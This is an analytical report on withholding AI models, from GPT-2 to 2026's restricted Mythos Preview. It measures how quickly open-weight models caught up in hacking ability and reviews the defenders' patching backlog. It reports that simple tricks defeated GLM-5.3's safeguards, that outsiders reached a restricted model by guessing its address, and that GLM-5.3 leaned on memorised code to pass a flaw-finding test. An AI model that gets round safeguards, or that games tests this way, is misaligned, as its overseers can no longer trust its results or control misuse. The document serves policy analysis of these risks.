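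Other critics thought GPT-2 was overrated. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) wrote that language researchers had reacted mostly negatively. Many called the model nothing special and suspected OpenAI of seeking media attention. One researcher joked that GPT-2 was dangerous because it had beaten the previous record on a test of predicting Wikipedia text by 0.8 (17.5 against 18.3, where lower is better). The gain was indeed small and the methods were familiar, but a small gain on a test can accompany a visible change in what a model writes, and even sceptics had seen few machines produce a coherent page. The digital rights group EFF took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but objected that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without enough evidence.

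The predicted flood of machine-written disinformation did not arrive in 2019, even after the Brown students' copy of GPT-2 was free to download. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes an essay in which Clark, who had since moved to Anthropic, looked back on the decision to withhold the model. Clark compared the forecast to an investor's bet that proves correct too late, because a person can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of predicting when. By 2024, anyone could retrain the smallest GPT-2 for $20, according to *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024).

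### GPT-3 behind an interface

OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-3, which it described in May 2020. It kept the weights private but let approved customers use the model on its servers from June. OpenAI had much the same fears as before, and hosting let it cut off customers who misused the model. Hosting also let it charge for a model that most customers could not have afforded to run. OpenAI ended the waiting list in November 2021.

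An open model of GPT-3's size took just over two years to appear, compared with six months for GPT-2. AI21 offered a hosted model of similar size in August 2021. In May 2022 Meta shared the weights of its own, OPT-175B, with researchers who applied, and that July the international research project BigScience let anyone download BLOOM. Shevlane notes that training GPT-3 needed at least ten times as much computing as GPT-2, which was more than two students could get through a contact at Google. OpenAI's hosted access also gave outside researchers a way to study GPT-3, so they had less reason to build their own model.

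A company with no concern for safety would probably also have kept such an expensive product private, so the long delay can't simply be credited to OpenAI's caution. Some misuse also didn't require a model equivalent to GPT-3. In June 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher retrained GPT-J, an open model about a thirtieth the size of GPT-3, on posts from an extremist-friendly section of the forum 4chan, then let it post there thousands of times. This was very nearly the automated abuse that OpenAI had described in 2019, though abusive posts were already common on the forum.

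### Image generators in 2022

In April 2022 OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, an image model that made pictures from written descriptions, and admitted users gradually from a waiting list. It feared the model would produce deceptive pictures of real people, sexual and violent images, and harmful stereotypes. It removed many explicit pictures from the training data and filtered requests while it studied how early users behaved. Google announced two comparable systems, Imagen in May and Parti in June, but released neither at the time, citing similar concerns.

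While DALL-E 2 still had a waiting list, many people used other image models. In June The Algorithmic Bridge, a commentator's newsletter, observed that DALL-E mini, a crude open imitation made by others, had become far more popular online than DALL-E 2. In August Stability AI began offering Stable Diffusion, which made pictures of roughly comparable quality to DALL-E 2's and ran on a good home computer. Its weights leaked during the hosted trial, and the company officially published them on 22 August, four and a half months after OpenAI announced DALL-E 2. OpenAI dropped its waiting list in late September and opened an API for DALL-E 2 in November. Competition may have hurried OpenAI, although the company said that lessons from early users had made wider access safe.

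In this case, serious harm followed. Stable Diffusion came with a filter for sexual images that users could switch off, and volunteers soon built free programs that made the model easy to run and adapt. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove images of child sexual abuse, reported that users of one dark-web forum had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images in a month. Its analysts examined about 11,000 of them and judged almost 3,000 to be criminal. Open models suit such offenders, who can retrain the models on photographs of real victims and use them without any company seeing what they do.

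OpenAI's and Google's caution probably did little to delay offenders from getting a capable image model. If either company had published its weights in the spring of 2022, offenders might have had one three or four months sooner, but neither was likely to do that. The realistic alternative was a filtered service open to everyone, which would have been a poor tool for making illegal images. Withholding DALL-E 2 also didn't deprive Stability AI of what it needed to build Stable Diffusion, which grew out of published academic research and used CLIP, a system for matching words to pictures. OpenAI itself had released CLIP's weights. A developer that wants to slow others down has to consider the components it publishes as well as the finished model.

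OpenAI's months of restraint reduced the harm from DALL-E 2, because the company could correct its filters while few people were using the model. The benefit lasted for users of DALL-E 2 but did not reduce harm from the open model.

### An unreleased chatbot and a cloned voice

Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot Claude in 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It feared misuse of Claude less than the commercial race that a strong public chatbot might set off. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the race began anyway. Anthropic opened access to Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

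Anthropic's restraint may have postponed that race by some months. It also left OpenAI to introduce the public to chatbots and gain, by one estimate, 100 million users in about two months. Nobody knows whether an earlier Claude would have attracted as much attention, or whether a young company could have found the computing power to serve that many users. If so, Anthropic gave up a great deal of influence for a short delay. It could not have predicted the length of the delay, which depended on a competitor's plans.

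In March 2024, OpenAI described Voice Engine, a model that could imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI had first developed it in late 2022 and gave it only to a few partners, who had to get the speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. The company was worried about impersonation in a year of many elections. While it withheld the model from the public, it urged banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity, a precaution that would help against any company's voice cloner.

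OpenAI's restraint came too late to prevent the misuse the company feared. Ovadya and Whittlestone had already noted in 2019 that criminals were using synthetic voices for financial fraud. The start-up ElevenLabs had sold voice cloning to the public by subscription since January 2023. Two months before OpenAI's announcement, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a fake President Biden told them not to vote in the state's primary. Withholding Voice Engine could still deny fraudsters a better or cheaper tool, but the marginal risk of releasing it was much smaller than the total harm from cloned voices. Clark reported in *Import AI 377* that Microsoft soon made a similar choice about VALL-E 2, which needed only three seconds of speech to clone a voice.

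### Limits of the comparison

Downloadable equivalents arrived after about six months for GPT-2, four and a half months for DALL-E 2 and two years for GPT-3. Training costs explain part of the difference, but Stable Diffusion cost about $600,000 by its founder's estimate, roughly twelve times as much as the students' GPT-2, and still appeared after a shorter delay. Each open equivalent also needed a sponsor, whether Google's cloud programme, Stability AI, Meta or, for BLOOM, the French state, which provided its supercomputer. Withholding a model therefore delayed an open version only until somebody with enough money had a reason to pay for one.

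Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and none has a control group. Nobody can tell whether the lack of visible misuse of GPT-2 was due to OpenAI's delay in releasing the full model in 2019, the model's weakness or the difficulty of spotting its output. Weakness is the most likely explanation, because misuse remained hard to find after the full model was publicly available. GPT-2 is therefore poor evidence for or against restraint. Withholding a nearly harmless model cannot prevent much harm, but the same delay might be valuable for a model that can break into computers.

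Holding back also served the developers' own interests. OpenAI gained fame from GPT-2 and income from GPT-3's hosted access, and Google had a reputation to protect when it withheld its image generators. Restraint can still reduce harm when it serves a company's interests, but these companies gave up little, so their behaviour is a weak guide to what a developer will do when it has more to lose. The public record also overrepresents announced cases. Shevlane found that Google, Microsoft and Facebook had each quietly declined to release models because of their risks, but could not get interviews with the researchers responsible. Such quiet restraint may be the most effective kind, but there is almost no public evidence about it to study.

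## How long a leading model stays ahead of its followers

Researchers had to use announcements and interviews to work out how long other developers took to catch up with GPT-2. Since 2025, several organisations have measured such lags directly by giving leading and following models the same tests. Their estimates for open-weight models range from three to ten months, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they measured.

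### What goes into a lag

Testers usually measure the lag by running a new follower model on a set of tasks, finding the earliest leading model that did about as well, and counting the months between the two release dates. This shows how far behind followers have been. But a developer deciding whether to withhold a model needs to know how long it will take somebody to match that particular model, which may be longer if the model is far ahead of the trend.

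The measured lead depends heavily on the choice of tasks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compared the open-weight model GLM-5.2 with Mythos Preview and other models on nine tests. These are six of the results, in per cent.

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 | School competition mathematics | 97.8 | 95.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 92.9 |
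| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in public code | 75.3 | 89.6 |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 |
| CTF-Archive | Hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench | Turning a known browser flaw into an attack | 21.4 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview both answer nearly all the mathematics questions correctly, so those scores show no lag. On PortBench, a private test whose answers developers can't have trained on, GLM-5.2 scored about half as high as Mythos Preview. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI ran its own unpublished programming test and found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

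Even hacking tests can partly measure memory. The security firm Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, to find them. Memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). Irregular had seen closed models rely on memorised code too, so this doesn't necessarily favour followers, but it makes both leaders and followers look better at finding unknown flaws than they are.

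Scores also depend on how much effort testers put into drawing out a model's ability. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5% to 10% when CAISI left out an answer format that Z.ai recommended. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), reports that GLM-5.3 solved 105 of 869 exploit-building tasks when given two hours per task and 130 when given six. Serious attackers will spend time tuning a model they have downloaded, so the lag can be shorter for them than a quick test suggests.

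CAISI tested the American models without outer safeguards such as filters to measure their full ability. The public can't use those versions, so an attacker who can't get past the filters may already find a downloaded model that is several months behind more useful.

Release dates are also an imperfect measure of the lead, because a company may have used its model for weeks or months before the public heard of it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has warned about this, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *What Epoch AI's 4-Month Capability Gap Means*. Closed developers keep their most advanced models out of the comparison, so the measured gap is probably too small. Followers also finish their models some time before publishing them, which offsets part of the error.

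### The British measurement

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of the lag in hacking ability. It tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in two ways.

One test was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. A technically trained person with little security experience could typically solve 18 of them, while the hardest eight normally need a specialist with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

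The other test used simulated computer networks that a model had to attack without help. AISI describes one in detail, a company network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Models had ten runs, with up to 100 million tokens in each. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the leaders in hacking.

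AISI concluded from these results that open-weight models were four to seven months behind. It had found a lag of six to ten months in its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

AISI puts less weight on the simulated networks because it has fewer of them than narrow tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan. The networks have no defenders watching for intruders, so success there doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-run company. AISI made no special effort to tune the open models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. The token limit seems to have mattered little, because each open model still matched the same closed models when AISI allowed 50 million tokens per task on its full set of 96 tasks.

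The followers were also much cheaper to run. AISI compared costs at the developers' advertised prices, using only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Open model | Cost per task | Closed model it matched | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 |

An attacker could make more than 40 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. Repeated attempts can make up for a high failure rate, so a lag measured in months may understate how much attackers gain when a follower is released.

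AISI warned that its figures don't predict how soon open models will match two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It counted their gains in hacking ability among the largest it had seen.

### Why other estimates differ

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index measures general ability instead of hacking, combining results from many tests into one score. In October 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by an average of three months, or about 7 points on the index. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) repeated the comparison in May for models released since January and found a gap of four months, or 8 points. Also in May, CAISI (2026) judged that DeepSeek V4-Pro was about eight months behind in general ability.

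| Estimate | Follower | Ability measured | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Open models of January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open models | General | 3 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | General | 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models | General | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 |
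| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Narrow hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow hacking tasks | 5 |

Two institutes measured nearly the same thing, the hacking ability of GLM-5.2 on fairly short tasks, and their results agree. The larger differences between estimates arise partly because Epoch AI averages over whichever open models are best at the time, while each CAISI figure describes one model, and DeepSeek V4-Pro was not the strongest open model for long. CAISI's private tests probably also lengthen its estimates of the lag in general ability, since followers do badly on PortBench.

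The hacking lag shrank over the same period in which the general lag grew. Both could be true, since Z.ai and others may have put more effort into programming and security than into other skills. But the one-month growth in Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag is too small to mean much. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, a score of 151.6, with a confidence interval from 148.4 to 159.3. That range extends from below the score of GPT-5, which was eight months older, to above the score of GPT-5.5, which came out three days later. The errors in different models' scores are probably partly shared, so the lag is more certain than this range suggests, though hardly to within a month.

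These averages don't measure how quickly followers would match an exceptional model. Epoch AI also combined about fifteen hacking tests, most of them on building exploits, and found that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend. If the trend had continued and open models had stayed four to seven months behind it, those models would have matched Mythos Preview 11 to 14 months after its announcement, in spring 2027.

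In July 2026 that still looked plausible. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had just released Kimi K3, and a joint test by the British and American institutes, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), put it well below the leading models. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2, but it never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best closed models reached that outcome in 20 of 41 tasks on average. In the simulated company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, while the best American models got to between 28 and 29, though Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. The institutes called these results preliminary and based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

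### GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, four months and a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and published the weights about two weeks later. In late September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits by itself. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that, in 410 attempts each, GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times (12.2%) and Mythos Preview 56 times (13.7%). With so few successes, this difference could be due to chance, and chance could also hide a real difference of several percentage points. By this measure, the lag from the announcement of Mythos Preview to the release of GLM-5.3's weights was just under five months.

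Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, because a dangerous open-weight rival supports its case for restricting access to such models. But it gains little commercially by reporting that a free model nearly equals one it had described as exceptional. Its interest is thus more reason to doubt its findings about GLM-5.3's safeguards than its findings about the model's ability.

Z.ai's own figures broadly support the claim about ability. It reported a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, close to the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. Z.ai's method gave GLM-5.2 three points more than CAISI's did, so the true difference may be somewhat larger. By August, though, the leaders had newer models, and two American ones score 78.0% and 76.5% in Z.ai's table. GLM-5.3 matched the leaders only at finding flaws, scoring 84.5% on the CyberGym test, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5 and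 83.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Independent testers also found a large improvement. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 realistic multi-stage attacks at least once, while GLM-5.2 had completed none, according to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. GLM-5.3's result was the best Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, though AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that it still trailed the leaders. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking. These tests confirm that Z.ai had advanced very quickly, but they did not repeat Anthropic's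 comparison with Mythos Preview.

Irregular's results also suggest a longer lag. It saw closed models begin to make similar progress on these attacks with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3. Like AISI's results for GLM-5.2, this suggests that followers may catch up faster at building a single exploit than at carrying out a long attack.

Anthropic also found that simple tricks usually defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards. This fits Irregular's tests, in which the model refused none of the tasks. GLM-5.2 had behaved similarly, refusing most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-building tasks with no stated criminal purpose. Z.ai said it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, Baptista and Chen reported, but it can't enforce these safeguards on downloaded copies.

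So far there is little sign of the harm one would expect from these findings. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, cited by Blanco, observed that by 6 October nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. That was only five or six weeks after the weights came out, and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used. Still, criminals may need months to learn to use a new capability. If so, withholding a model for five months prevents less harm than five months of misuse at its eventual level would cause.

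### Why followers catch up

Restraint can lengthen the lag only if followers depend on something the leader withholds, and often they don't. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Digital Today reported that, in AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the hardest narrow cyber tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview. It also became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated network attacks. AISI took this as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

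CAISI's figures show the two models less evenly matched. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on hacking puzzles (70.5% against 65.6%) but much worse at building exploits (40.7% against 57.2%). OpenAI could not have copied most of these abilities in 16 days, so it must already have been working towards them, and nothing Anthropic withheld in April could have stopped that work.

Distillation is the way of catching up that restricted access could most plausibly block. The White House and Anthropic have accused Chinese developers of distilling American models. In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House said that distilled models don't match the full performance of the originals, although they can seem to on selected tests. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this had been true a few months earlier but was not always true now, citing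 GLM-5.1's hacking ability as an example. If Lebovic is right, either distillation passes on more capability than the White House thought or Chinese developers add a good deal themselves.

Z.ai's published account of GLM-5.3 fits both explanations. The model has the same base as GLM-5.2, so every improvement came from post-training, the later stage that refines a model's behaviour and skills. Distillation usually happens at this stage, but so does practice on tasks that a computer can mark. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that Z.ai attributed the gains to more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding, and to artificial training environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) adds that Z.ai specifically had the model practise finding flaws.

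The test scores suggest that GLM-5.3 gained much of its ability through practice rather than copying. Graphistry had suggested that the previous model, GLM-5.2, was a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored well above the results that CAISI recorded for both of those models, and a pure copy would be unlikely to beat its originals by so much. Z.ai might instead have used outputs from newer American models. Few outsiders could query Mythos Preview, so it is a less likely source than models on general sale. If one company withholds its model, a copier can still use the next best one available.

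Published methods help followers too, as the Brown students showed when they built their copy of GPT-2 from Grover's code. A developer can withhold its papers and code along with its model, but it can't withdraw what the field already knows or control what followers publish. By the time Z.ai's model card showed 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 in a month, other developers had already posted modified versions and were no longer affected by what Anthropic withheld.

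Rivals also learned from Anthropic's announcement that such a capability was achievable, and therefore where their own efforts might succeed. It is unclear whether this influenced Z.ai. The company wrote that hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up post-training, which suggests that some of that ability was a by-product of the model's improved programming skills. But Z.ai had also deliberately trained the model for security work.

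Anyone who stole a leading model's weights would catch up immediately. Withholding the model from customers doesn't prevent theft, because the weights are still on the developer's servers, where only good security protects them.

If restricted access slowed followers much, they should take much longer to match a withheld model than one on general sale. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came four months after Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which anyone could buy, and matched it on short hacking tasks. Mythos Preview was a much bigger advance than Opus 4.6, and few people could use it, yet GLM-5.3 nearly matched it at building exploits less than five months later. These two comparisons aren't conclusive, since Z.ai might have been faster still with full access to Mythos Preview. But they give little reason to think that Anthropic's restraint delayed Z.ai by more than a few weeks or months.

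## Claude Mythos Preview: what a restricted release did in 2026

If restricting Mythos Preview did little to slow Z.ai, its main benefit must come from what defenders did before GLM-5.3's weights became public at the end of August. They had a little under five months from Anthropic's announcement.

### From internal use to general sale

Anthropic had already begun its own search for flaws in February 2026, when it used an early snapshot of the model to examine open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain (Anthropic, 2026). By 7 April the model had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). In tests it reproduced flaws and built a demonstration attack at the first attempt in 83.1% of cases. It also found several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the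 system that runs most of the world's servers, and combined them without help into an attack that gives complete control of a machine. Anthropic wrote that more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched at that point.

Anthropic said it held the model back because it expected such abilities to reach other developers soon, including some who might not deploy them safely, and it wanted the most important software repaired first. About 50 organisations got access. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counts twelve major technology companies among the launch partners. The partners searched their own code, while Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects.

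In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration access, but it leaves out nearly all of the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers that Anthropic thought would probably need the most advanced tools.

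daily.dev's *Unauthorized users reportedly gain access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model* describes a group on the chat service Discord that reportedly got around the restriction through an outside supplier, after guessing the model's web address from the pattern of Anthropic's other addresses. Anthropic said the incident had not affected its systems. Such access lets intruders use a model but does not give them its weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out.

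On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards robust enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either. One week later it released Claude Mythos 5, which is modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. That month the public got access to Fable 5, a related model with safeguards, but a US government directive then interrupted access.

Anthropic had wanted safeguards that stop attackers without getting in defenders' way, and it probably hadn't worked out how to build them in a week. It seems to have settled for safeguards that stop nearly everybody, then lifted them for customers it had vetted. By October it had merged Glasswing with its vetting programme for security professionals, as Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted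 Cyber Teams* (2026) gives test results for Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 simulated attack tasks. For customers without vetting, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt, and for vetted defenders they blocked 46. For authorised penetration testers, whom clients pay to attack their systems, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, as many as it did without safeguards.

Blunt safeguards of this kind might have been possible in April too. If so, the restriction kept ordinary customers from using a strong general-purpose model for two months, and protected the public only from whatever misuse would have got past those safeguards. Anthropic said in its May update that no company had yet developed safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse that could cause severe harm.

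### What the partners found

In that update, published on 22 May, Anthropic reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month. Most partners had found hundreds each. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. The figure from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, was the most informative because it counted repairs and could be compared with results from an older model. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Some of that increase may reflect extra effort.

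The Hacker News reported that partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's open-source scanning had added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these flaws were serious. The partner figure comes from a survey that only some partners answered, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

Neither total shows how many flaws the partners repaired. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own products quietly, so outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out. By Anthropic's count, that part accounts for about 4% of the flaws verified so far.

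Some indirect evidence points to a surge in repairs. Epoch AI counted the high-severity and critical flaws that 21 notable organisations, all users of Mythos Preview, had entered in the public catalogue of software flaws. The numbers exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. Companies usually publish a flaw in their own product once they have a fix, so many of these entries probably represent completed repairs. The count doesn't measure how many of the flaws an attacker could have used.

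### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

The open-source figures are much less encouraging. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them serious. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of the serious ones. They judged 1,587 to be real and 1,094 to be as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

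The latest figures are from 2 November. The table combines data from the dashboard where Anthropic (2026) tracks its reports with the totals that KIberblick took from that dashboard. It covers flaws of every severity.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
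| Patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The share has doubled, but the backlog has also grown. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported 3,491 more flaws and maintainers patched 532, so the number of reported flaws without a known patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic reported nothing new.

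In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still within the 90 days that its policy normally allows before it publishes a flaw. Some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, so the count misses some patches. And maintainers were so overloaded that some asked Anthropic to slow down. The 90 days have since passed for the flaws reported by May. Only 629 flaws in total had known patches by November, so at least 967 of the 1,596 that Anthropic had reported by May still had none more than five months later.

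VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) put the number of repairs lower still, at 217, with only 15 since early September. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and has a commercial interest in the subject, but its figure is accurate for what it measures. KIberblick explains that 217 flaws are marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while 629 is the number for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. The larger number is the better measure of repairs. The ledger can also be out of date. Garrity (2026) noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic did not update it between 22 May and about the start of September.

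Not everything in the backlog is a real flaw. Anthropic's figure of 94.2% genuine findings covers only the 6,376 that outside firms have checked, about 17% of the total, and it counts as genuine both duplicates and problems that maintainers decline to fix. On 8 October Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Results were poor for curl, a data transfer tool that much other software relies on. Its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, had received 45 reports by early November. Of the 34 published ones, 19 were not security flaws, six were minor and nine still awaited assessment, according to VulnCheck. Curl is unusually well tested, so other projects probably get more from such reports, but each report still takes someone hours of work.

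The shortage is therefore in people who can check reports and write repairs, and Poireault quotes Anthropic describing itself as "bottlenecked" on its own human reviewers. A model that is better at finding flaws does little to relieve that shortage. Some of the fastest repairs in May were made with Claude Opus 4.7, a model that any business customer could buy. Anthropic reported that companies using it through the product Claude Security patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were fixing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers. KIberblick, which runs its own small AI-assisted search for flaws, checks every finding and attaches a demonstration before sending a report. It says that maintainers have fixed the flaws in 80% of its 120 reports. These numbers are small and self-reported, but they suggest that checking more thoroughly and sending fewer reports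 would have made better use of the head start.

A patch protects only users who install it. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* notes Anthropic's caution that its count of patches does not mean that users have the fix. A head start must give defenders time to check, report and repair vulnerabilities and to install the patches, but Mythos Preview greatly shortened only the search for vulnerabilities, which comes first. Anthropic said in June that many partners were also using the model to help write patches, but the November figures give little sign that this had reduced the burden on open-source maintainers.

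### Was the model as exceptional as Anthropic said?

The argument for restricting Mythos Preview fails if attackers could already carry out the same attacks with older models. The forum post *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* calls this the main point of contention. According to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun dismissed the reaction to the model as "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could achieve similar results. Even the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who had warned that the model would be a disaster in criminal hands, later wrote in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that he was "50/50" on whether people had overstated its abilities.

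Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and reached different conclusions about finding flaws and building exploits. On exploits, its index showed Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, but Epoch AI had no doubt that the advance was large.

Sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many tests, yet had been released to the public without catastrophe. Epoch AI found two reasons why the models had seemed so similar. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, while the partners received a much stronger version in April. Both models also scored near the maximum on several tests, which hid the difference between them.

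Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws. Discoveries surged at the same time as spending, including the credits that Anthropic gave its partners, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The start-up AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. But recognising a flaw that another model has already found is easier than discovering it in a large body of code, so this result doesn't show that the small models could have found the flaws themselves. The curl project is a fairer test, because its developers had already searched the code with other AI tools. In the spring, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, and Stenberg saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools.

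The security company Semgrep also distinguished between finding flaws and exploiting them. In July it found that GLM-5.2 beat Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code at detecting one common type of flaw. But its co-founder Drew Dennison told SC Media that "detection was never the party trick", and that no open-weight model was then close to Mythos Preview at producing working exploits.

Mythos Preview was furthest ahead in writing working exploits, which attackers need, so keeping it from the public withheld something that criminals could not easily get elsewhere. Defenders, who mostly need to find and fix flaws, could have done much of that with models already on sale. The partners' main advantage may have been fewer false alarms. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview produced fewer than older models because it could test a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it.

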